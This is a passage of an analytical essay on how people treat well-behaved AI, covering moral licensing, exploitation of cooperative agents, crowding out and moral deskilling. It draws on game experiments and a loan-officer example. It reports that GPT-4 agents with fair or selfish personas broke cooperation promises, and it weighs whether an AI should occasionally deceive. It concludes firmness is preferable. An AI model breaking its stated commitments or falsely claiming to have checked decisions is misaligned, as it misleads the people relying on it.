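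A deed can earn moral credit without requiring a sacrifice. Monin and Miller's students gave up nothing when they rejected a sexist remark, but they did have to take a stand. An officer who watches the AI block an unfair refusal has taken no stand, like the men who only read the statements. If she agrees with the AI's flag and rewrites the decision herself, any licence she then feels would come at least partly from her own fair act, even though the AI prompted it.

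The officer gains moral credit in her own eyes only if she feels that the AI's fairness says something about her, and in other people's eyes only if they think it does. The punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that other people might not give her this credit, since an AI's good advice made a person who ignored it look worse. Observers might still be lenient about an unrelated lapse, which the experiment didn't test.

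Each of the AI's flags shows that the AI was fair, but also that the officer had drafted an unfair refusal, so a manager who reads the flags has reason to think less of her. Head office and customers see only the final decisions, so they may give her credit for the branch's good record. Licensing through reputation is therefore most plausible when the officer deals with people who can't tell her work from the AI's.

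### Does an AI count as an observer?

If the AI counted as an audience, the officer would be under observation all day. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, tested whether people feel judged by an AI. They asked 128 people in Britain to imagine buying a £1,000 computer online with a 10% discount voucher. The shop mistakenly took off 30%, and the buyer could report the error or keep the extra £200. People were more willing to keep the money when dealing with an AI agent than with an employee called Alex (5.41 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). They also worried less about making a bad impression on the AI, and this statistically accounted for the difference.

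A second experiment, with 241 people, found a similar difference, although the reported standard deviations are too large for the seven-point scale described. Feeling less judged had the most influence on people who cared little about being moral and thought the shop would never find out. In a third experiment, some participants first wrote about a time they had worried about what someone thought of them, but this did not make them feel more judged by the AI. Espartel and colleagues conclude that people feel unjudged because they don't believe an AI can judge them, and that reminding them of judgement in general doesn't change this.

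The paper also lists eight earlier studies of customers dealing with robots, AI or other machines. Four explain customers' unethical behaviour by how much guilt the customers expected to feel. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found less moral engagement towards artificial agents than towards humans.

All three of Espartel and colleagues' experiments used imaginary purchases, with no real money at stake. None of the participants had done a good deed beforehand either, so the experiments can't show licensing. They do suggest that licensing is less likely when the only observer is an ordinary AI. If the officer doesn't feel judged by the AI, she can't count on its good opinion of her to excuse later misconduct. But working alone beside it is then much like working unobserved, which removes some of the restraint that a human colleague's presence would provide. She could therefore behave worse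 beside an AI than beside a colleague without feeling that anyone's good deeds entitled her to.

A visibly principled AI may affect people differently from Espartel and colleagues' shop agent, which only served the customer. A system that objects to a refusal as unfair has already judged the officer's work, and she may care how it judges her, particularly if it explains its objections. The AI may also keep a log that her manager reads, so a person would see her conduct too. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by telling some people that the AI evaluates their conduct, others that a manager will read the log, and the rest neither.

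### When choosing the AI is the good deed

The closest experiment to a test of moral licensing with an AI was about energy use. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people in Britain chose between two fictional language models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Of these, 173 also saw an energy label that rated the five-star model F and the three-star model B. The label raised the share who chose the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%.

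If this green choice gave people moral licence, they should then have used the AI more. Among the people who saw the label, those who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4.0 for the others, and their prompts were about as long. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models were the same system, so differences in quality could not have affected use.

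This experiment tests self-licensing, because the good deed was the participant's own choice of the greener model. The model itself did nothing good that participants could take credit for. To test licensing by a teammate, the experimenter would have to assign people an AI, let them watch it do something good that they had no part in, and then measure how they behave on their own.

Even as a test of self-licensing, the experiment could have missed a real effect because its groups were small. Of the people who saw the label, 68 chose the efficient model and 105 chose the other. With groups of this size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, but the largest replication that Kuper and Bott cite found an effect of only 0.15. Detecting an effect that small with the same probability would take about 1,400 people in two equal groups. About 120 would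 be enough if the effect were 0.51, as Rotella and colleagues estimate for people who know that someone will see what they do.

Because participants chose their own model, the two groups may also have differed from the start. The label had more influence on people with strong environmental attitudes, who may use technology sparingly anyway. People who chose the efficient model were less satisfied with it (median 5.33 versus 6.00), apparently because they expected it to be worse. Their lower satisfaction could have reduced their use and hidden any increase from licensing.

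Klesel and Messer's design resembles the position of the bank's managers more than the officer's. The managers chose the AI, and if they chose it partly for its fairness, they can count that choice as a good deed of their own. They might then feel freer to cut the staff who handle complaints. Klesel and Messer's participants chose alone at a screen, but managers usually announce such a purchase to their board, their staff and the public. According to Rotella and colleagues, that audience makes licensing more likely.

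## Taking advantage of an AI that always cooperates

Moral licensing requires a prior good deed, but people may also treat a well-behaved AI badly simply because they can get away with it. Exploitation here means defecting because you expect the other side to cooperate no matter what you do.

Suppose the loan officer and the AI share a queue of applications, and each should take some of the long, messy ones. The AI accepts any file she gives it, so she keeps the easy ones and gives it the rest. This harms applicants if their files then wait longer, even though it doesn't harm the AI.

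Exploitation differs from complacency because the officer knows she is skipping her share, and from licensing because she doesn't need to feel that anyone's good deed has earned her a rest. If the AI began returning messy files to officers who had skipped their share, exploitation should fall, because they would no longer benefit from it. Complacency and licensing should hardly change, because neither depends on what the AI does in return.

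### Distrust or exploitation?

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. They may not trust the machine to cooperate in return, which would make cooperating risky. They may also be exploiting a machine they expect to cooperate.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) separated these explanations by asking people what they expected of their partner. In one game, the first player could end it with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for the first player. Distrust can't explain selfishness at that stage, because the second player already knows her partner has cooperated.

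| Game | Does defecting against a cooperative partner pay? | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | Yes | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | No | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | Yes | 43% | 22% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, 52% expected cooperation from the AI and 59% from a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 54% cooperated with the AI and 71% with a human.

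The stag hunt tests whether people just wanted to beat the AI, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating. The difference in how often people cooperated with human and AI partners was small in this game and not statistically significant, so personal gain seems to matter more than winning.

In the reciprocity game, the partner took a risk to benefit the participant, with nothing extra to gain. Participants who then kept everything for themselves felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI. Karpus and colleagues suggest that a human who cooperates seems to make a sacrifice that calls for one in return, while a machine seems only to follow its design. They warn that publicising AI's benevolence could make people more willing to exploit it.

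### Does anyone lose?

Taking points from a program may not be an ethical lapse. In some of their replications, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the trust game, but an institution's loss may trouble them less than a particular person's.

Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on more recent experiments in which AI made decisions for people. Partners who knew this responded with less trust, fairness and cooperation, and everyone ended up worse off. Some of that may be distrust rather than exploitation, but people evidently cooperate less with an AI even when it acts for another person.

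The penalty is not universal, though. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with the AI, compared with 34% of the Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated about equally often with the AI and with humans (42% and 41%).

Japanese players who exploited the AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, although the players reported their feelings only after the game. Japanese players may still exploit AI more than they exploit humans, since 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a human, ten percentage points more than with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

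### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

The AI agents in those games copied how often humans cooperated, so they did not differ in character. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) varied the agents' character in an experiment with 1,152 Chinese students. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two short messages to the other.

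The partners were either other students or agents running on GPT-4 with one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to raise both players' payoffs and help its partner. The fair agent considered both players' payoffs but gave its own somewhat more weight. The selfish agent considered only its own. No agent was instructed to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", though not which persona a machine had. Their results were as follows:

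| Partner | Students' cooperation rate, compared with human partners | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the AI broke | Partner's trustworthiness, from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Baseline | 75.5% | 45.2% | Does not apply | −0.59 |
| Fair AI | 3.8 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 1.45 |
| Cooperative AI | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 2.42 |
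| Selfish AI | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −1.42 |

Students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans (*d* = −0.11, not statistically significant), but clearly less with cooperative agents (*d* = −0.52). Yet they rated both kinds of agent as more trustworthy than humans, and the cooperative kind as the most trustworthy, so believing that a partner was honest evidently did not make them honest in return.

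Some of the machine penalty remained with fair agents. Students broke their word to them more often than to humans, but also reached agreements with them more often. Multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements that students kept gives 41% for human partners, 38% for fair agents and 26% for cooperative ones. The two differences nearly cancel out for fair agents, so overall cooperation looks the same as with humans.

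Students also rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent than the fair ones (−0.10 versus 0.50). Among students with AI partners, those who thought their partners were intelligent cooperated more, but trustworthiness ratings did not predict cooperation. Some students may have seen unconditional generosity as naive.

The penalty for always cooperating is better established than the advantage of fair agents. In this half of the experiment, the sessions with human, cooperative and selfish partners took place in Kunming, but those with fair agents took place in Xi'an. Some of the difference between the results for fair and cooperative agents may therefore come from differences between the students in the two cities.

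The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. They cooperated with fair agents 4.1 points more than with cooperative ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. These students could usually tell that an AI partner was a machine. Wang and colleagues consider their main results unchanged in this setting, but the cooperative agents' disadvantage against humans was also much smaller (*d* = −0.19) and was not significant in every statistical test.

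The experiment is fairly direct evidence about well-behaved AI, because it varied the agents' conduct and measured choices that affected people's earnings. But nobody described any agent as principled, and the students did not play with a human afterward. The results show how people treat a generous AI, but not whether the experience changes how they treat each other.

### What people think everyone else does

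After the game, students could earn a bonus by correctly estimating how often the others had cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with humans (*d* = 0.65). Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some expected others to return the agents' generosity and some expected others to exploit it.

This belief about the norm predicted a student's own cooperation better than any rating of the partner did. This finding suggests that generosity can fail because it leaves people unsure how others respond to it. An officer who thinks all her colleagues dump messy files on the AI will probably feel little shame about doing the same. If she thinks they all take their share, she may feel that dumping hers cheats them.

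However, the students gave their estimates after playing. People often assume that others behave as they do, so a student who had defected ten times might have guessed that everybody else had defected too. An experimenter could test which caused which by telling some participants, before they play, that an earlier group mostly cooperated with the AI, and telling the rest that an earlier group mostly did not.

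Students' expectations about others don't fully explain why they cooperated less with AI partners either. Among students with some of the same expectations, those with human partners still cooperated more than those with AI partners.

### Should an AI sometimes break its word?

Wang and colleagues also related students' cooperation to the share of promises that the agents broke. The fitted curve rises at first, falls as broken promises become common, and then levels off. Apart from a constant, its equation is

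2.87*f* − 9.65*f*² + 5.96*f*³,

where *f* is the share of promises broken. This peaks when *f* is about 0.18. It is tempting to conclude that an AI should break its word now and then, so that people don't take it for granted.

The curve only weakly supports that advice. It combines all three personas, and every cooperative agent is at the end where no promises are broken. The rise from that end therefore largely repeats the comparison between cooperative and fair agents, which also differed in other ways.

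Broken promises were also rare. On average, a student who played ten rounds with fair agents reached about nine agreements and saw less than one broken. If the broken promises were spread at random, about four students in ten never saw one. Those students must have been responding to something else, such as the agents' messages.

The experiment also combined three traits that an AI could have separately:

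- Firmness is withholding cooperation from a partner who has defected or seems likely to.
- Fairness is giving weight to one's own share as well as the partner's.
- Dishonesty is promising to cooperate and then defecting.

The fair agents showed all three to some degree, and the cooperative agents showed none, if fairness includes looking after oneself. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning judged that the agents broke promises mainly because they feared exploitation or an unequal result. An AI with the same fears could instead say that it won't cooperate, but no agent in the experiment was designed to be both firm and honest.

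### Firmness without deceit

A later experiment came closer to that combination. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The AI usually opened by cooperating, rarely defected first and usually punished a partner who defected. When it could chat, it often said it would reciprocate.

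Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with the AI, in 84% when they could chat once before each game, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. Participants who instead chatted with a human before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. So participants did not show a machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people, when the AI mostly kept its word.

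An AI that retaliated could discourage defection, because a player would expect to lose more in later rounds than they gained by defecting. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points per round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator received 37. Defecting therefore gained the player seven points in that round. If the AI then defected for the rest of the game, the player would earn 13 fewer points in each later round than under mutual cooperation. Four more rounds followed on average, so the expected loss was 52 points.

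The AI was just as firm without chat, but people had to defect to find that out. Stating the rule in advance may explain the difference. But chat also let people agree on a plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the agreement.

Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions with AI chat at one university and the rest at another, so differences between the students may account for some of the results. The threat of punishment also gives a purely selfish person a reason to cooperate. Someone who behaves well because the AI would retaliate hasn't necessarily become more considerate, and may behave differently with a partner who can't retaliate. In Wang and colleagues' game, no partner could retaliate, because nobody met the same partner twice.

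Two other studies count against the case for deceit. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people committed to cooperating and did so when their partner consistently kept its own commitment, whether the partner was a human or an AI. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 2,000 people in a public goods game, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Letting players only reward or only punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines but left the machine penalty in place, while letting them do both eliminated it.

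A direct test would use four AI partners. Participants would meet a new partner every round, and each partner would have a record of what the participant did in the previous round.

| AI partner | When it defects | What it says beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Never | Promises to cooperate |
| Firm and honest | After the participant defected in the previous round | Says that it will defect, and why |
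| Firm and deceptive | After the participant defected in the previous round | Promises to cooperate |
| Erratic | At random, as often as the firm partners | Promises to cooperate |

Comparing the generous partner with the firm and honest one would show the effect of firmness. Comparing the two firm partners would show whether deceit has any further effect. The erratic partner would show whether people respond to punishment or merely to unpredictability. To test fairness separately, half of each kind of partner could say they also want a fair share, without behaving differently. A final round with a human would show whether any effects carry over to people.

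Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence favours an AI that is firm over one that deceives. Outside the laboratory, an AI that sometimes lies about what it will do can also harm other people. If the bank's system occasionally claimed to have checked a refusal when it hadn't, the officer might become more vigilant, but some applicants would be wrongly refused.

### Choosing an AI that can only cooperate

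So far, the exploited partner has been an AI, but in Ao and Wu's model it is a person who lets a moral AI act for them. For example, traders might make deals with strangers through AI agents. Each trader chooses either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which lets its user decide whether to cooperate. Both traders see which kind the other has chosen before either acts.

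Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma that pays *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. There are two types of people, and nobody can see another person's type:

- Selfish traders care only about these payoffs, so they defect whenever they can.
- Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction *b* from mutual cooperation, so they prefer to cooperate with someone who will do the same.

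As explained earlier, a conditional cooperator with a free choice cooperates only if she thinks the other trader's chance of cooperating is at least

κ = (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

With the same values as before (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *b* = 3), κ is one half. Suppose 40% of traders are conditional cooperators. Without a moral AI, a trader would have at most a 40% chance of meeting someone who cooperates. That is below κ, so everybody defects and earns 1.

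The moral AI changes this because it makes a promise to cooperate believable. Suppose one conditional cooperator adopts it while nobody else has. When she meets another conditional cooperator, the other trader sees that she must cooperate and cooperates too. The outcome is then worth 6 to her instead of 1, counting the extra satisfaction. When she meets a selfish trader, she gets 0 instead of 1. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile when 5*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/6. In general, the cutoff is (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*).

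Not all conditional cooperators adopt it, however. If all the others had, she could keep her freedom, cooperate with each of them and still protect herself from selfish traders. When *x* lies between the cutoff and κ, the share of conditional cooperators who adopt the moral AI settles at

1 − (1 − *x*)(*P* − *S*) / [*x*(*R* + *b* − *P*)].

With *x* = 0.4, this is 70%, so 28% of all traders use the moral AI.

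### How selfish traders gain

The moral AI then works against the people who want it:

1. A selfish trader keeps the unconstrained AI and earns 5 from every user of the moral AI.
2. A conditional cooperator earns only 3 from such a user, because she prefers to cooperate.
3. Conditional cooperators who use the moral AI themselves earn nothing from selfish traders.
4. Selfish traders therefore earn more on average, and their share of the population grows.
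5. As conditional cooperators become rarer, a user of the moral AI meets fewer people who will cooperate with her, and demand for it falls.

The model's results below use the same payoffs. Earnings exclude the extra satisfaction *b* because, in the model, only material success determines which type spreads.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish traders' average earnings |
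|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

At first, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish traders gain much more. The process stops when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population. By then, nobody uses the moral AI and everybody defects again. If the moral AI had never existed, nobody would have cooperated either, but conditional cooperators would still be 40% of the population.

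This theory is about which kinds of people become more common, which Ao and Wu distinguish from an erosion of moral preferences within a person. They offer no data on how quickly this shift would happen, or on whether real markets reward selfishness in this way. The selfish traders in their theory never feel guilty, whereas about a third of American second players in the trust game cooperated with an AI when they could have exploited it.

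The model gives no reason to prefer a slightly unreliable moral AI either. Suppose the AI's constraint fails 10% of the time, leaving its user free to defect. Other conditional cooperators still trust it enough to cooperate, so it becomes a little more attractive to use. But selection against conditional cooperators then continues until they make up 15.5% of the population rather than 16.7%. If instead traders can see each other's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful and people abandon it sooner, when conditional cooperators still make up 20.8%.

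### The right to refuse a partner

Ao and Wu also consider what happens if either trader can walk away after seeing the other's AI. If one does, both receive a payoff *o*, which is better than being exploited but worse than mutual cooperation.

In one possible outcome, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish trader who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners and earn *o*, which is less than the 3 he earns by cooperating, so he adopts the moral AI out of self-interest. Selfish traders and conditional cooperators then earn the same, and conditional cooperators stop dwindling.

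But refusal does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose *o* is 0.5 and 15% of traders are conditional cooperators who all use the moral AI and refuse everybody else. They complete only 15% of their possible deals and earn 0.88 on average. Selfish traders exploit nobody, but they mostly deal with each other, earn 1 each time, and average 0.93. A selfish trader who switched to the moral AI would also earn only 0.88, so he has no reason to switch. Conditional cooperators can therefore decline below one sixth, the share at which the process stopped before.

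Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what traders expect each other to do. If a marketplace admitted only moral AIs, its members would know what to expect from each other, since nobody there could exploit the others.

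## When AI takes over considerate acts and moral judgement

The loan officer used to phone applicants before sending a refusal, because she thought a letter alone was unkind. Suppose the AI now sends each applicant a warm explanation and answers questions about it. She may stop phoning without meaning to exploit anyone, because the AI already seems to be looking after the applicants.

Crowding out occurs when a person's own motive or habit weakens because an outside system supplies the same behaviour. Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to notice and judge moral problems through lack of practice. An officer has lost a habit if she no longer thinks of phoning applicants but would do it well if her manager asked. If she phones but doesn't notice that the applicant has misunderstood the decision, she has lost an ability. A reminder may be enough to restore the habit, but rebuilding the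 ability takes practice. Crowding out can also lead to deskilling, since someone who stops making the calls stops practising.

### Fines, controls and goodwill

The classic studies of crowding out are about money and rules. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The researchers suggest that parents had felt obliged to arrive on time, and that the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy.

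In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one participant decided how much to give up for another's benefit, and the other could either require a small minimum or leave the choice open. On average, people gave less when the other required a minimum. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and found a much weaker effect. Some people still responded badly to control, but usually not enough to outweigh the gain from requiring a minimum.

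Neither study closely matches the case of an AI that writes kind letters, because the AI doesn't charge the officer money or impose anything on her. But the day-care result raises the worry that, with AI too, a sense of duty may not return when the arrangement that displaced it ends.

### Two ways to avoid a crash

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested machines that intervene when people have to give way to each other. Pairs of Americans used the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. A driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed down by 75%. Each driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank until they reached the far end. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything.

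This is the game of chicken. A driver gets *b* by going straight while the other gives way, and *b* − *c* by giving way. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. Drivers who take turns giving way average *b* − *c*/2 each, which is more than they would get if both gave way every time.

In the main experiment, 120 pairs of people played ten rounds each, with 15 pairs in each condition. Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once when they came close to each other and left the drivers to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not already done so. Some had both aids and some had neither. Half of the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

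| Driving aid | Rounds in which one driver gave way, without messages | Rounds spent taking turns, without messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made drivers more likely to give way but did not reliably increase turn-taking. With automatic steering, no pair took turns. Drivers who could send messages did so 42.3% of the time with no aid, but only 15.3% with automatic steering. They also approached each other so fast that when one driver swerved early, it was often too late for the other to benefit.

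### Lost judgement or changed incentives?

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference to human agency. Automatic braking gives drivers more time to make a decision, while automatic steering can make it for them. This explanation fits the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who programmed cars became more cooperative. Those people still chose to be considerate, but did so in advance.

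But automatic steering also changed the incentives. Two drivers who both go straight now earn *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is what the automatic swerve costs them. If *c*\* is no larger than *c*, going straight earns at least as much as giving way, whatever the other driver does. Taking turns would still earn more if *c*\* were above *c*/2, but in practice the automatic swerve cost little. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including pairs who took turns without it. It is hard to call this a moral decline, because the drivers gave up a courtesy they no longer needed.

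The pairs with both aids help separate the explanations, because the researchers made the automatic swerve more costly for them than a manual one, and taking turns again paid best. Even when these drivers could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 32.0% for pairs with only the braking aid. This suggests that automatic steering did more than remove a financial reason for courtesy. But these drivers also had less to lose, because driving straight at each other delayed them rather than losing them the whole bonus.

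The researchers classed driving as purely self-interested 13.6% of the time without an aid and 79.3% of the time with automatic steering. This increase deserves less weight than its size suggests, because it seems mostly to reflect how often people relied on the aid. The researchers gave drivers no credit for making room when the car did the swerving, so leaving the swerve to the car generally counted as self-interest. Without messages, drivers left the swerve to the automatic steering 88.3% of the time, and the researchers classed them as self-interested 88.0% of the time.

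Automatic steering is also a poor stand-in for a well-behaved AI, because it avoids crashes without being considerate. A better test would use a car that automatically gives way on alternate rounds. This would replace the driver's judgement but keep the courteous behaviour, and drivers would still benefit from taking turns. If they then failed to take turns when they had to steer for themselves, incentives could not easily explain the failure.

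### After the steering is switched off

In a supplementary experiment with another 60 people, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off halfway through the ten rounds. The 15 pairs that gained it quickly began giving way less. The 15 pairs that lost it did not give way significantly more in the last five rounds than the researchers would have expected if it had stayed on. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the social effects of the steering aid can continue after it is removed.

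This is some of the closest evidence of carry-over, but it is thin. With 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery. The drivers also kept the same partner, whom they had just watched drive straight ahead for five rounds, so they had good reason to expect that to continue. Giving each driver a new partner would show whether their habits had changed or only their expectations of each other.

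*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of people. It tested automatic steering but not automatic braking. Without steering assistance, pairs who could send messages took turns in 24.7% of rounds with robot cars and 17.3% with virtual cars. With steering assistance, no pair took turns in any condition. The virtual-car results offer the clearer confirmation, because the robot-car results are so close to those from 2023 that the two papers may share some data.

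Drivers' comments suggest that automatic steering also affected how much they thought about the other person. One driver with automatic steering "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Another driver, without it, reported taking turns and added, "I am courteous in real life." The researchers chose these comments as illustrations, so the comments don't show how common either attitude was.

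### When a robot does the encouraging

*The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing crowding out, because its robot performed the same considerate act that people were already performing. The 117 participants, teenagers at a high-school programme at Yale, worked in 39 groups of three and ranked household items by how useful they would be for survival. Two members of each group first worked together with a small talking robot, while the third worked in another room with a second robot. The third member then joined the other two as an outsider for the remaining 30 minutes.

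In 29 groups, the robot encouraged all three members equally. It gave hints, made sounds such as "mm hmm" and praised people by name for their ideas. In the other ten groups, it only answered questions.

Praise by name seems to have led outsiders to talk a little more. They talked 1.2 percentage points more of the time in the minute after the robot praised them than in the minute after it praised someone else. The other two members talked 2.2 points less after being praised. Over the whole session, though, outsiders did not talk detectably more in groups with an encouraging robot.

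The researchers also timed the small signs of encouragement, such as "yeah" and "okay", that participants gave each other. When the robot only answered questions, outsiders received an average of 28.0 seconds of encouragement from other participants, and the other members received 14.9. When the robot was encouraging, outsiders received about 19 seconds from other participants, judging by the published averages, and the other members' average barely changed, at 15.3.

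The evidence for this drop is weak. The robot's encouragement significantly narrowed the gap between outsiders and the others (*p* = .045), but outsiders with and without this encouragement did not differ reliably when compared directly. Only ten groups had the less talkative robot.

Sebo and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that teammates felt less obliged to welcome the newcomer when the robot was already doing so. They did not measure this sense of obligation. If the robot had simply left people less room to speak, encouragement for the other members should have fallen too.

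It is unclear whether the outsiders were worse off. They did not report feeling less included, and the robot gave each of them about six remarks by name and roughly eleven shorter sounds, so they may have received more encouragement in total even though a smaller share of it came from people. The experiment is fairly direct evidence on crowding out, because it varied a machine's kindness and measured people's kindness to each other. But saying "yeah" requires hardly any sacrifice, and nobody presented the robot as principled.

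### Helping colleagues under an algorithmic manager

People may also become less considerate even when the AI does nothing considerate. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 people. Employees were less motivated to help others when algorithms carried out management tasks than when humans did.

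*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) describes one of its experiments, in which about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company while either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated them. The workers were then asked to advise others on writing slogans. Those managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice than those managed by a person, and their advice was worse. The two groups' slogans were about equally good, so a company that looked only at the slogans would not have noticed a problem.

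Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people under algorithmic management come to see others more as objects. In another study, people read about a manager who did or did not use an algorithm, either to evaluate workers or to plan their schedules. The algorithm reduced the motivation to help only when the manager used it for evaluation.

These results concern AI managers, while the loan officer's AI is closer to a colleague. But her AI also evaluates her work whenever it flags a refusal, especially if the flags count towards her annual review. The effect differs from crowding out, because the algorithm does not take over the job of helping colleagues. The studies do not show whether a fairer or more principled algorithm would have the same effect.

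Algorithmic management doesn't seem to weaken every kind of motivation. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 workers did repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but this did not harm workers' motivation or their sense of fairness. This result is compatible with algorithmic management making people less willing to help others, if they can still work hard for themselves.

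### The argument for moral deskilling

So far the concern has been that people stop doing considerate things they could still do. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that they will lose the ability to judge what to do. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, makes the argument about soldiers and automated weapons, but its main steps are general:

1. Acting well takes skill as well as good intentions, because each situation makes its own moral demands.
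2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice, with correction from others who already have it.
3. When machines make the judgements, people get less practice.
4. People who have never made such judgements themselves are not qualified to overrule the machine.

The fourth step is a problem for any organisation that relies on human oversight. A bank may keep an officer in charge of its AI because she can recognise an unfair refusal, but her successor, who has only approved the AI's decisions, may not be able to.

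Vallor's argument applies even to well-behaved AI. She asks readers to imagine weapons that make better moral decisions than the best-trained soldiers, and argues that something would still be lost, because moral skill is valuable in itself. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject that claim and still worry about oversight, since even a very good AI will sometimes be wrong.

Whether the third step holds depends on how people and the AI divide the work. Soldiers who supervise dozens of weapons, with a fraction of a second to veto each action, get almost no practice in moral judgement. The loan officer still drafts her own refusals, and the AI's flags give her the correction the second step calls for, so her judgement could improve. It is more likely to weaken if the AI drafts the refusals and she only approves them.

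It is also uncertain how specialised moral skill is. The moral judgements the officer makes at home and among friends may keep her general judgement in practice, but they probably won't teach her to recognise when an unusual income has misled a lender. Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. She also acknowledges that computers have relieved many workers of mindless tasks and given them more demanding ones.

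### Evidence over months and years

No study appears to have tested people's moral judgement before and after months of working alongside a well-behaved AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect consistent with AI displacing human interaction and reflection.

There is more evidence of deskilling outside ethics. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites research in which long-term dependence on expert systems, an older kind of decision software, weakened people's skill at those tasks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a trial of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies, and a paper by Liu and colleagues reporting that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working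 alone. Judging fairness may be similar where it depends on recognising patterns, such as a misread income. These studies provide little evidence about whether a person continues to care.

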